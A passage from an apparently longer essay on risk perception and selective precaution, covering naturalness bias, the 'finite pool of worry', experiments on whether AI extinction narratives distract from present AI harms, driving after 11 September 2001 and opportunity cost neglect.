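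Self-driving cars allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can present the same death rate for a human driver and for a machine. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu did this in a 2019 study that asked 499 people whether certain levels of traffic risk were acceptable. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be equally acceptable. The stated odds were the same for both kinds of car, so uncertainty about the odds should not explain the difference if people believed the figures.

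In three studies with 4,566 people, published in 2021, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found one reason people demand that self-driving cars be much safer than human drivers. Most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is merely safer than the average driver seems more dangerous to them than driving themselves. They also found that people are averse to relying on algorithms. Overconfidence about one's own driving has little to do with whether self-driving cars are new, and it should matter less to a passenger choosing between a taxi with a driver and one without. If passengers still demand that the driverless taxi be several times safer, researchers would have to look for another explanation, such as distrust of the safety figures or a dislike of change. They could then ask the same passengers again after a year of regular rides, when the technology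 is familiar.

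## The belief that natural risks are benign

Some people may oppose genetically modified food mainly because it isn't natural. Sunstein thinks this attitude influences precaution more widely. In his account, people treat nature as the reference point for loss aversion, so they see human interventions as damage and give little weight to improvements on nature. Psychologists use the term *naturalness bias* for the presumption that natural things and risks are safer or better than man-made ones.

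Naturalness bias and status quo bias often favour the same option, because natural things usually came first, but they can conflict. If someone has taken synthetic vitamins for twenty years, status quo bias alone will make her want to keep taking them, while naturalness bias may tempt her to switch to a bottle labelled "natural".

### What toxicologists and the public believe

Sunstein relies on a survey published in 1992 by Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic, in which 85 per cent of toxicologists disagreed that natural chemicals are, as a rule, less harmful than man-made ones. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter version of the paper, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic report that 170 toxicologists and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, completed the questionnaire.

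Sunstein writes that "most people" think natural chemicals are safer. The survey shows a large gap between the public and the experts, but it may not show that a majority of the public holds this view. Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011), in *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, report that 45 per cent of the public called natural chemicals generally less harmful.

The result held up in Canada, where Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues surveyed 150 toxicologists and a representative sample of 1,506 adults for *Intuitive Toxicology II*. Among the toxicologists, 84 per cent disagreed with the statement, while 56 per cent of the public agreed with it and 38 per cent disagreed. Fewer than a third of the toxicologists who received the survey returned it. The American study had also found that toxicologists in industry see chemicals as more benign than their colleagues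 do, but only 14 per cent of the Canadian toxicologists worked mainly in private industry, so their views can't explain such a large majority.

Both surveys also found that the public pays little attention to dose. Many people regard a chemical as either safe or dangerous, and expect even a small exposure to a carcinogen to cause cancer. A person who thinks this way and also trusts nature will worry about a trace of synthetic pesticide on an apple but not about the chemicals the tree makes to protect itself. Scott and Rozin, in *Actually, natural is neutral*, cite an estimate that 99.99 per cent of the pesticides people eat, by weight, are natural. Weight is a poor measure of danger, but they add that natural pesticides cause cancer about as often as commercial ones do. That claim comes largely from animal tests, and only about half of the Canadian toxicologists agreed that a chemical that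 causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans.

Sunstein's other examples are weaker. His figures for radiation deaths in England show that a natural hazard can be larger than a man-made one, but they do not show which one the English thought was larger. He calls tobacco a product of nature that the precautionary principle has ignored, yet the Canadian public rated smoking the greatest health risk in the survey. He also quotes a claim that organic food is riskier than food grown with synthetic chemicals. In a footnote he concedes that critics have disputed it, partly because one of the studies behind it tested "premium" chickens that were not organic.

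### Better for you, or better in itself

People give two kinds of reason for preferring natural products. *Instrumental* reasons concern what the product does, such as whether it is healthier, tastes better or causes less pollution. *Ideational* reasons are moral or aesthetic beliefs that natural things are better in themselves. Evidence can show that an instrumental reason is mistaken, but someone with an ideational reason may accept all the evidence and still prefer the natural product.

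Paul Rozin and colleagues tried to separate the two in 2004, in studies of undergraduates and of a representative sample of American adults.

1. They asked people to choose between natural and artificial versions of foods and medicines. Many preferred the natural version, more so for foods than for medicines.
2. They told people that the two versions were equally healthy or, for medicines, equally effective. Anyone who had chosen the natural version only for its benefits should now have been indifferent, but the great majority still preferred it.
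3. They told people that the two versions were chemically identical. A majority of those who had preferred the natural version still did.

Rozin and colleagues concluded that a substantial part of the preference is ideational. That conclusion follows only if people believed what they read. Meng Li and Gretchen Chapman reported in 2012 that most Americans do not believe that a natural product and its synthetic copy are identical. People in such studies also judge a natural vitamin to be safer than a supposedly identical synthetic one. Someone who suspects that manufacturing left a residue in the synthetic tablet is being cautious about her health, but the third step wrongly counts her reason as ideational.

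Another finding suggests that instrumental reasons matter. People prefer natural products more strongly for preventing an illness than for curing it, apparently because they think natural products are safer but weaker. When researchers described them as riskier and more potent, the pattern reversed. A preference for nature in itself would not depend on whether the product was for prevention or cure.

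Judgments of what counts as natural are harder to explain by concerns about health. Scott and Rozin describe a manufacturer adding sugar to tomato paste, which people think makes the paste less natural. If the manufacturer then removes the sugar, the paste has its original contents again, but people consider it less natural than when it contained the sugar. People seem to judge naturalness by how many times someone has altered the paste.

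### From opinions to choices

Surveys may exaggerate the preference for natural products, since respondents don't have to act on their answers. So Brian Meier and colleagues ran four experiments in which people made what they believed were real choices (Dolan 2024, *People overwhelmingly choose "natural" products, from chocolate to drugs*). In the first, 174 students could try a drink that would supposedly improve their strength, and 84 per cent chose the "natural" drink over the "synthetic" one, though both were water. In the second, 52 students could volunteer to receive a blood-clotting drug through a finger prick, and 73 per cent of those who agreed chose the natural drug. In the other two, 84 per cent chose the natural option when offered chocolate that might upset the stomach, and 66 per cent did when offered stickers with natural or synthetic ink.

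Neither drink was the status quo, so people seem to prefer natural things even when they have no status quo to protect. The sticker results suggest that they do so even without a health risk, although people also rated the natural stickers as better made. But the experiments can't show how strong the preference is. If the two drinks were otherwise equal, a student who cared only slightly about naturalness would choose the natural one as surely as a student who cared a great deal. Making the synthetic drink a little cheaper or more effective would have distinguished these students.

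*Americans believe in the benevolence of nature* (2024) reports a survey of 301 people in five states with frequent natural disasters, including Florida and California. About 85 per cent of them scored above the neutral point on a scale of belief in nature's benevolence, though on average they mildly disagreed that natural medicines usually work better than artificial ones. The belief was no lower among people who had experienced a natural disaster, either directly or through friends or family. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that vivid memories determine what people fear, since a hurricane should leave a vivid memory of nature being dangerous. People may blame the particular hurricane, or the officials who prepared badly for it, rather than nature in general.

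### The same harm from two causes

The belief matters most for selective precaution if it makes people judge equal harms differently. Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) tested this in four experiments in *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards*. One comparison, described in slides for a talk (Siegrist, 2018), involved oil that killed more than 1,200 birds. The oil leaked from a platform in one version and seeped naturally through cracks in the sea floor in the other. People judged the outcome more negatively when humans had caused it.

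Siegrist and Sütterlin also found that people evaluated nuclear power more negatively than solar power even when given identical information about their risks. They attribute this to people's existing feelings about each technology, which influenced how they interpreted the information. This supports the affect heuristic, but it is only indirect evidence of naturalness bias because solar panels are man-made too.

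Rudski and colleagues compared harms to people. They gave 185 participants, mostly undergraduates, ten pairs of events. Both events in a pair caused the same injury or loss, but one was mainly natural and the other mainly artificial. Participants said which event they would prefer if one had to happen, and which was scarier, more dangerous, more likely and more unfair. The table shows how many participants chose each event in five of the pairs. The remaining participants had no preference or did not answer.

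| Harm | Natural or artificial cause | Preferred natural / artificial | Found natural / artificial scarier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe sunburn | Beach or tanning bed | 136 / 13 | 35 / 76 |
| Electrical burns | Lightning or power line | 86 / 28 | 127 / 27 |
| Lung cancer | Genes or smoking | 81 / 44 | 122 / 17 |
| Evacuation of a town | Volcano or power plant accident | 115 / 9 | 26 / 112 |
| Deaths of 30 elderly people | Heat wave or carbon monoxide | 79 / 31 | 16 / 148 |

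In all ten pairs, more people preferred the natural cause than the artificial one. They usually found the artificial cause scarier, as Sunstein would expect, but lightning and inherited cancer were exceptions. Most participants thought lightning was scarier than a power line, yet those with a preference mostly chose to be burned by lightning. Fear therefore can't be the whole explanation. Some preference for natural causes also remained after Rudski and colleagues controlled statistically for how scary, dangerous and bad each event seemed.

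The pairs differ in other ways, however. A day at the beach is more pleasant than an hour on a tanning bed. In another pair, a stabbing involves malice, whereas a dog bite does not. Participants also called the artificial cause more dangerous in nine of the ten pairs, even though the injuries were equally severe. They may reasonably have been judging typical cases rather than the ones described, since car crashes kill people more often than hiking accidents do.

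To check whether blame explained the results, Rudski and colleagues asked 91 other people about responsibility and outrage. This group was more outraged by the artificial cause in seven of the ten pairs. A preference for natural causes seemed to remain even when blame and outrage were equal, but that analysis used only ten averages, so it is weak evidence that blame doesn't matter.

### Tampering with nature

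Some people may accept both natural and artificial things but dislike it when humans alter one to make the other. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued in 2000 that the well-known ratings of dread and newness did not capture this. In his surveys, the belief that a technology tampers with nature helped predict how risky people thought it was, even after accounting for the older ratings.

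In 2019 Kimberly Wolske and colleagues applied the idea to climate policy by asking Americans about several ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. People supported planting trees more than using machines to capture the gas, partly because the machines seemed more like tampering with nature. Both methods are deliberate interventions in the atmosphere, so the objection must be to how the intervention works.

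A prediction of this kind doesn't show that dislike of tampering *causes* people to see a risk, because someone who already thinks a technology is dangerous has a reason to call it tampering. The measures can also overlap. A scale of aversion to tampering that Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues published in 2020 includes the statement that altering nature will be humanity's downfall, and anyone who agrees with that already believes the risk is high. An experimenter could avoid the problem by describing the same crop, with the same yield and test results, as the product of either selective breeding or gene editing.

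Researchers have studied genetically modified food more than any other case. Scott and Rozin think that much of the opposition is moral and largely independent of risk. They point out that opponents happily eat maize, tomatoes and chicken, which centuries of selective breeding have altered genetically. Many opponents also agree that modifying food would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought it was acceptable. But Scott and Rozin grant that people may not mean such statements literally, and Edward Royzman, Corey Cusimano and their colleagues have seriously questioned whether the statements measure moral conviction at all. In other experiments, moral opposition fell when marketing openly presented a modified food as man-made. Some people may therefore object less to the technology than to its use on something they expected to be natural.

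### The track record of natural things

People have used many natural foods and remedies for centuries, which is some evidence that they are safe. The evidence is stronger when more people have used the product and when someone would have noticed any harm.

1. Suppose *n* people take a product and each has a chance *p* of liver failure. The chance that none of them suffers it is (1 − *p*)^*n*.
2. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A trial in which 3,000 patients take a new drug without a single case therefore makes a risk above about 1 in 1,000 unlikely.
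3. If 3 million people have eaten a certain root and nobody has ever linked it to liver failure, the same formula suggests that the risk is below 1 in a million.
4. But villagers may not connect a death with a root that the victim ate years earlier. If they would notice the connection in only one case in 1,000, then 3 million eaters are worth only 3,000 closely watched patients, and the root's record is no better than the trial's.

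Long use is therefore good evidence that a substance does not poison people quickly, but not that it is safe over many years. People smoked tobacco for centuries before doctors established that it causes lung cancer. Most toxicologists seem to take a similar view of medicines. Only 23 per cent of those in the Canadian survey agreed that an untested prescription drug with 20 years of use is safer than a new one that has passed the required tests.

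A remedy's track record also applies only to the use that produced it. Chinese physicians had long prescribed the shrub ephedra, but in the 1990s American companies sold it for weight loss. Scott and Rozin report that doctors linked it to dozens of deaths before the government banned it. They add that herbal and other supplements, which are exempt from the approval process for medicines in the United States, send about 23,000 people a year to emergency rooms. They give no comparable figure for synthetic medicines, so their evidence shows that natural remedies can be dangerous, but not that they are more dangerous than synthetic ones.

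The track record supports a preference for *old* products over new ones. It gives someone a reason to choose a familiar vegetable over a recently invented food additive, but an equally good reason to choose aspirin, which has been on sale since 1899, over an extract from a newly discovered plant. It can't explain why Meier's students chose the natural drink, because neither drink had a history. It also gives no reason to prefer a natural vitamin to an identical synthetic one, unless the buyer doubts that they are identical.

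### Someone to answer for the harm

People can blame an oil company for a leak, demand compensation and make it install better valves, but they can't do any of this when oil seeps from a crack in the sea floor. This difference justifies judging the company's conduct more harshly. It often also justifies spending more effort on preventing leaks than seeps, since punishing one company may deter others. If participants meant this when they called the human oil spill worse, they made no mistake.

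Responsibility doesn't make the injury itself more harmful, though. The leak and the seep each kill 1,200 birds, so a regulator who can save them from either at the same cost has no reason based on the birds' welfare to prefer one. Blame gives the victim of an electrical burn a reason to prefer the power line, because she may be able to sue the electricity company, but more of Rudski's participants chose the lightning. They may not want to be the victim of someone's negligence, which is understandable, but that wish isn't evidence about which hazard is more dangerous.

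Governments have responsibilities for natural hazards too. Much of the arsenic in American drinking water comes from natural rock, and it harms people in the same way as arsenic from a factory. The public concern over arsenic shows that people don't always treat natural poisons as benign, though many probably didn't know where the arsenic came from.

### Systems nobody fully understands

Sunstein accepts one reason for caution about human intervention. Nature often consists of systems, and changing one part can have unintended effects. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930. Tests on individual users would not have revealed that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which scientists realised only in the 1970s.

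Scott and Rozin reply that anyone could have raised the same fear about antibiotics, water filtration and computers, and that later technology has often repaired the damage done by earlier technology. They are right that we can't use a fear that applies equally to every invention to decide which ones to stop. But their examples are technologies that turned out well, and chlorofluorocarbons would have supported the opposite conclusion. It is more useful to ask which interventions are most likely to cause damage that people can't repair.

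In a footnote, Sunstein considers one answer, an "abruptness heuristic" that makes rapid, large-scale changes seem especially dangerous. He finds it reasonable, but points out that many human changes are slow, while earthquakes and floods are sudden and natural. He also cites the ecologist Daniel Botkin, who rejects the idea of a balance of nature because ecosystems are always changing. Botkin's argument weakens the belief that any departure from the present state is damage, but it doesn't show that ecosystems can cope with every change. A species that adapts to slow warming may die out if the warming is fast.

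Concern about complex systems can therefore justify some of the aversion to tampering with nature. The concern applies to spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, or to releasing a modified plant that can spread and that nobody could recall. It applies much less to a modified plant that can't reproduce outside a greenhouse, and hardly at all to synthetic ink on a sticker. If people's objections come from this concern, they should weaken when the change is small, slow and easy to reverse.

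Someone may still prefer natural food after accepting that it is no safer, that nobody is to blame and that no ecosystem is at risk. She then values naturalness for its own sake, much as other people value handmade furniture, and toxicological evidence can't prove her wrong. Her preference is a reason for her to buy natural food, but a weaker reason for a ban, because a ban on golden rice would also take the rice away from people who need its vitamins and don't share her preference.

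## Does fear of one risk crowd out others?

Loss aversion or trust in nature may lead people to judge a technology harshly even when they know what they would lose by restricting it. Sunstein goes further and argues that people often don't notice what they would lose. Fear of a nuclear accident might crowd out a person's worry about coal smoke. Or she may never have connected closing a nuclear plant with burning more coal, in which case her fear didn't crowd out any worry.

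If people can worry about only so much at once, reminding someone who fears a nuclear reactor about the dangers of coal should have little effect while she remains afraid of the reactor. If she just hadn't thought of coal, the reminder may change her mind.

### Four things that might run short

Elke Weber, who argued that people take precautions when they feel worried, called the supposed limit a *finite pool of worry*. Her hypothesis is that more worry about one threat leaves less for others. Writers often use the phrase loosely, for any of four kinds of crowding out:

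- **Attention** is what people think, talk and read about. A front page has only so many columns, so more of one subject usually means less of another.
- **Worry** is how concerned people feel. Nothing in logic prevents someone from becoming more worried about two threats at once.
- **Support for policy** can change while worry stays the same. A voter may be as concerned about the climate as ever and still want to postpone a carbon tax until a recession ends.
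- **Money and official time** run short whenever a budget is fixed, because an inspector who spends the week on pesticides can't spend it on wells. But a frightened parliament may also vote for a larger budget.

The early evidence that people can worry about only so much at once was weak. As Ekinci and van Lange (2023) point out in *Lost in between crises*, the first experiment to test this, by Hansen and colleagues in 2004, had 14 participants, all farmers. Those who read a forecast of a very dry spring worried more about the climate and less about other risks, such as political uncertainty, than those who read about past seasons. The share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem also fell from 47 per cent in 2006 to 35 per cent in 2009, as the economy collapsed, but politicians changed their messages about the climate over the same period, which may explain the fall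 just as well.

### The pandemic as a natural experiment

COVID-19 allowed a much better test, because it was a frightening new threat that arrived suddenly and affected almost everyone. If worry is finite, people should have become less worried about older threats.

Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023) tested this in the United States, Italy and China in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The team concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

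A 2020 poster by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, describes an earlier version of the analysis, which used about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When COVID-19 took up a larger share of the news and of Twitter, the shares for climate change and terrorism fell, but those for unemployment and the economy rose. The pandemic therefore drew attention towards the problems it was causing and away from unrelated ones.

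The effects on individuals were small. According to the supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, when the logarithm of daily cases rose by one unit, how much people thought about climate change tended to fall by 0.01 and how much they worried about it to rise by 0.01. Worry about the economy rose by 0.06. Terrorism is a useful comparison because few people would connect it with a virus. How much people thought about it fell by 0.02, and their worry about it did not measurably change.

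*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports on surveys of the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change is, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Belief that climate change is real and that people cause it rose very slightly. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose COVID-19.

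Meanwhile, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 to 0.064 per cent. People probably talked about the climate less. If they had only tweeted more about other things, the total number of tweets would have had to more than double to produce this fall, and tweets with the word "covid" made up only 1.5 per cent of the total.

Other surveys also mostly found little or no decline in environmental worry during the pandemic. In *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023), which uses a large German panel, people became more concerned about health and the economy without becoming less concerned about the environment. However, Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry' for climate change?*, found a small decrease in climate worry in a representative Norwegian panel (N = 7,998) followed from January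 2020 to January 2021.

Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh defended Weber's hypothesis in a study of climate tweets from 2019 to 2021. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022), the tweets contained less fear and anger as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. People may have felt less worried, or the angriest people may have found something else to tweet about, in which case the result is more evidence about attention.

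### Two limits of the pandemic surveys

A survey can't easily detect that people have stopped thinking about a danger, because the question reminds them of it. If someone hasn't thought about climate change for three months and an interviewer asks how serious it is, she will probably answer as she did the year before. Her worry seems undiminished, although it didn't influence her during those months. This may partly explain why attention fell in these studies but worry didn't.

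Climate change is also a hard threat to crowd out. Earlier studies found that the 2008 recession displaced it, but Evensen and colleagues suggest that it has since become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. The dangers that Sunstein says people overlook are much more obscure. Few Americans in 2001 had a settled opinion about arsenic in private wells, so a new fear might have driven out what little concern they had. The pandemic surveys show that a well-known worry can survive a crisis, but Sunstein's critics would need to show that concern about obscure dangers can too.

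### When one worry adds to another

According to a rival hypothesis, *affect generalisation*, worry about one threat spreads to others. In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a newspaper story about someone's death and then estimate how many people die from various causes. The story raised their estimates about as much for unrelated causes as for causes similar to the one in the story.

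Ekinci and van Lange tested the two competing hypotheses in two British experiments in May 2021, with about 400 people in each. Half of the participants read a gloomy article about COVID-19 and wrote down what worried them most about it. The others read about the history of doors. Everyone then decided how much of a possible £10 bonus to give to charity.

The pandemic article raised anxiety by about 11 points out of 100 in one experiment and 16 in the other, but hardly affected donations. Compared with people who read about doors, those who read it gave 5 pence more to fight climate change in the first experiment (95 per cent confidence interval from 56 pence less to 65 pence more) and 21 pence more to help refugees in the second (45 pence less to 87 pence more). They were also no less interested in reading about social issues. Neither hypothesis predicted this, though the two effects might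 have cancelled out. The people who read about doors were living through the pandemic too, which makes any difference harder to find.

In analyses they had not planned, Ekinci and van Lange found some support for the idea that worry about one risk spreads to others. People who had been closer to COVID-19, through their own illness or that of people they knew, gave more to both causes. But this is only a correlation, and sociable or sympathetic people might both know more people who fell ill and give more to charity.

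War is a more severe test of whether worry is a fixed quantity. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56 per cent were highly worried about suffering from extreme weather within three years, compared with 44 per cent of those who reported a relatively low impact. If worry were fixed, the people with the most to fear from the war should have worried least about the weather. However, the survey took place only once, so the people who reported the greatest impact may always have been more anxious. Worry about the weather also didn't rise steadily with the impact of the war, since only 40 per cent of the middle group were highly worried.

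The evidence on support for policy is more mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe survey experiments by Genschel and colleagues in which Europeans who read about COVID-19 or Russian aggression as well as the climate supported climate policies less than people who read only about the climate. In an experiment by Rinscheid and Koos, the war did not reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action. A message about two crises has less room for each, so the drop in support in the first experiments may be partly because people read a weaker argument for climate policy.

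### Stories about extinction and concern about present harms

A similar dispute has arisen over artificial intelligence. Some critics think that warnings of human extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

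Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three preregistered online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Apart from a control group that read nothing, participants each read five headlines with short introductions on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing similar across topics.

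Participants then rated immediate harms in up to three ways: whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The *P* values are adjusted because the researchers tested 69 hypotheses.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability, experiment 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
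| Likelihood, experiment 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Impact, experiment 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| AI's capability, experiment 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability, experiment 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, experiment 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, experiment 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases. The exception, a fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, narrowly missed statistical significance. Reading about extinction may make a deepfake seem less important without making the reader less worried about it. But the fall did not recur in the larger third experiment. The unadjusted *P* value there (0.45) implies a confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, so if the headlines lowered perceived impact at all, they probably did so by no more than 0.2 points out of ten.

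The headlines were a mild treatment, however. They raised belief in AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points out of five in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants rated such disasters less likely than immediate harms whatever they had read. The experiments therefore can't show what would happen to someone who became deeply afraid of extinction. (How people come to hold such fears is a separate subject.)

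The extinction headlines also didn't displace other news in the experiment, because the control group read no headlines. In a real newspaper, a story about extinction may replace one about biased hiring software, which is closer to what many critics object to. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms. It concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against the simple claim that individuals get distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Survey participants can give both dangers a ten, but a foundation with $10 million has to choose which projects to fund.

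The claim about institutions needs separate evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that even if hype and investment have grown along with talk of extinction, ChatGPT may have caused all three. The commentary *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates the opposite case when it concludes from the experiments that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

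### Driving instead of flying

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying for a time, and some drove instead. This is the best-known case in which avoiding a dreaded risk seems to have increased a familiar one. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal road accidents in the last three months of 2001 with those in the same months of earlier years. He estimated in 2004 that about 350 people had died on the roads because they avoided flying, more than died aboard the four hijacked planes.

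Later estimates were higher. In 2006 Gigerenzer extended the period to twelve months, during which traffic on interstate highways was unusually heavy, and put the number at about 1,500. In a 2009 study that allowed for weather, trends and other influences, Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon attributed 327 deaths a month in late 2001, and as many as 2,300 in total, to the attacks.

Not everyone accepts that extra driving was the cause. Jenny Su and colleagues argued in 2009 that stress had made people drive worse. They noted that deaths had risen mainly in the Northeast, near the attacks, along with citations for alcohol and drugs in fatal accidents. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 that differences in extra driving best explained why deaths rose more in some regions than in others. Driving increased more near New York, but the availability of highways and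 cars in a state mattered more. In Spain, which has less of a car culture, Alejandro López-Rousseau found that people took fewer trains after the 2004 Madrid bombings but did not drive more, and that road deaths did not rise.

The case for substitution therefore seems fairly strong, though the number of deaths is uncertain. This doesn't show that the drivers were foolish, since nobody knew in September 2001 whether more hijackings would follow. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated in 2003 that driving the length of a typical non-stop flight was about 65 times as dangerous as flying it, even on the safest highways. To choose driving for safety, a traveller would have had to believe that flying had become at least 65 times as dangerous as before, which was conceivable for a few days but hard to defend for a year.

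Accident counts don't show why a traveler chose to drive instead of fly. Her fear of hijackers may have left her less worried about the road, or she may have known that driving was dangerous and preferred to be in control. She may also have wanted to avoid the new security checks, which had made flying slower. Or perhaps she considered only whether flying was safe, without comparing it to driving.

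### Side effects that never come to mind

If she never compared the two, she showed system neglect. Dörner's simulations suggested that people overlook side effects even when they aren't afraid, but his participants had to manage a complicated region, which anyone might find difficult. Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Erik Eyster found a similar error in a much simpler setting in *The Demand for Bad Policy When Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (2018).

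In one experiment, people played a game in pairs and voted on whether to change its rules. The following numbers show how such a vote can go wrong.

1. Two players each choose to cooperate or to act selfishly. If both cooperate, each gets $9. If both are selfish, each gets $5. If only one is selfish, that player gets $11 and the other gets $3.
2. Acting selfishly pays $2 more whatever the other player does, so both do it and get $5.
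3. A proposed tax takes $1 from anyone who cooperates and $4 from anyone who is selfish. A voter who assumes that both players will go on being selfish expects to get $1 instead of $5, and votes against the tax.
4. But under the tax, cooperating pays $1 more than acting selfishly whatever the other player does. Both players will now cooperate, and each will get $8.

Most participants voted against changes that would have helped them in this way, and for changes that brought an immediate benefit but removed the reason to cooperate. They underestimated how much other people's behaviour would change, and the researchers showed that this mistake influenced the votes. Participants had nothing to dread, so fear can't have made them overlook the indirect effect.

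Support for a precaution can rest on the same mistake. If a pesticide is banned, farmers may spray something else, lose part of the crop or plough more land. Someone who assumes that nothing else about their farming will change sees the ban as a pure gain in safety. The experiment doesn't show how often voters overlook such effects when campaigners and newspapers are there to point them out.

### Forgetting what else the money could buy

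The most common side effect of a precaution is that it uses up money. Economists call the best alternative use of a resource its *opportunity cost*. In *Opportunity Cost Neglect* (2009), Shane Frederick and colleagues asked people whether they would buy an entertaining video for $14.99. When the alternative was "not buy this entertaining video", 75 per cent chose to buy it. When the alternative included a reminder that they would keep the $14.99 for other purchases, only 55 per cent did. People already know that unspent money can buy other things, but they hadn't been thinking about it without the reminder.

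The effect has replicated, though it is usually smaller. In 2018, Arnout Plantinga and colleagues reported five experiments with 2,325 people and found it equally strong among rich and poor, although people with little money might be expected to think harder about what else they could buy. A 2023 meta-analysis by Adam Maguire, Emil Persson and Gustav Tinghög, covering 39 studies and about 14,000 people, put the average effect at 0.22 standard deviations, enough to reduce the share of buyers from 75 to about 67 per cent. Persson and Tinghög also found that reminders make people less willing to spend public money, a decision closer to those regulators make.

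These experiments suggest that people might support spending $200 million on a clean-up, even if they would rather spend it on vaccines, because nobody mentioned vaccines. But most people would still have bought the video after the reminder, so we shouldn't expect a reminder about vaccines to change most people's minds about the clean-up.

### Displaced or never noticed

The evidence favours neglect over displaced worry. People who became more afraid of a virus or a war seldom became much less worried about the climate, and reading about extinction did not make people care less about deepfakes. Yet people overlook indirect effects and alternative uses of money even when calm. They also respond to reminders, as parents in New York seem to have done when asbestos removal closed the schools, whereas people whose worry had run out should be harder to persuade.

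Fear of one risk can lead people to neglect others by taking up their attention. Someone frightened of a nuclear reactor may not notice that closing it means burning coal, even if she would worry about coal as much as ever when asked. The pandemic studies show that a new threat can push other subjects out of conversation and the news. They don't show that it stops people from thinking through the side effects of a particular precaution, which Sunstein's account requires.

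Neglect alone doesn't explain why people choose one precaution over another. Someone who forgets opportunity costs will overspend on asthma as readily as on nuclear waste, and someone who ignores side effects will ignore those of a new drug as well as those of a delay. What people overlook depends on which proposal they are considering. Fear may therefore have most of its effect earlier, by leading people to ask whether to close the reactor rather than how dangerous coal is.

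## Do these biases explain what governments regulate?

Even when people want a reactor closed, ministers, judges, budgets or lobbyists may prevent it. Laboratory experiments can show that a gruesome description raises what people would pay for safer water, but not that it changes what a ministry bans. Researchers therefore compare rich countries, which face many of the same hazards and have access to the same science but restrict different things.

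### Each country's own fears

In *Precautions against What?*, Sunstein (2005) argued that the availability heuristic helps to explain why nations fear different things. He cited, for example, a comparison of Americans and Canadians that Neal Feigenson, Daniel Bailis and William Klein made after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 outbreak in Toronto of SARS, a dangerous lung infection. Americans put their own chance of serious harm at about 8 per cent for terrorism and 2 per cent for SARS, while Canadians put theirs at about 6 and 7 per cent. All four figures are far too high, but each country gave the higher figure to the threat that had struck it, which fits the theory.

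He also cites the political scientist David Vogel, who traces much of Europe's growing caution in the 1990s to a few scandals. The best known were mad cow disease and the failure of French officials to protect haemophiliacs from blood infected with HIV.

Sunstein calls his explanation of national differences "only a hypothesis", because nobody had collected comprehensive data on what different nations fear. He adds that small accidents, magnified by availability cascades, can send similar countries in different directions. That may be true, but it means the theory fits almost any pattern of national differences.

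These biases seem at first to explain why nuclear power fared differently in the United States and France. After Three Mile Island, Americans had a frightening accident of their own to remember, and their utilities stopped ordering reactors. France had no comparable accident, and by 1990 it got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear plants. *Nuclear power and the public* (Slovic, Flynn and colleagues, 2000) compared public views in the two countries because Americans resisted nuclear energy while the French appeared to embrace it.

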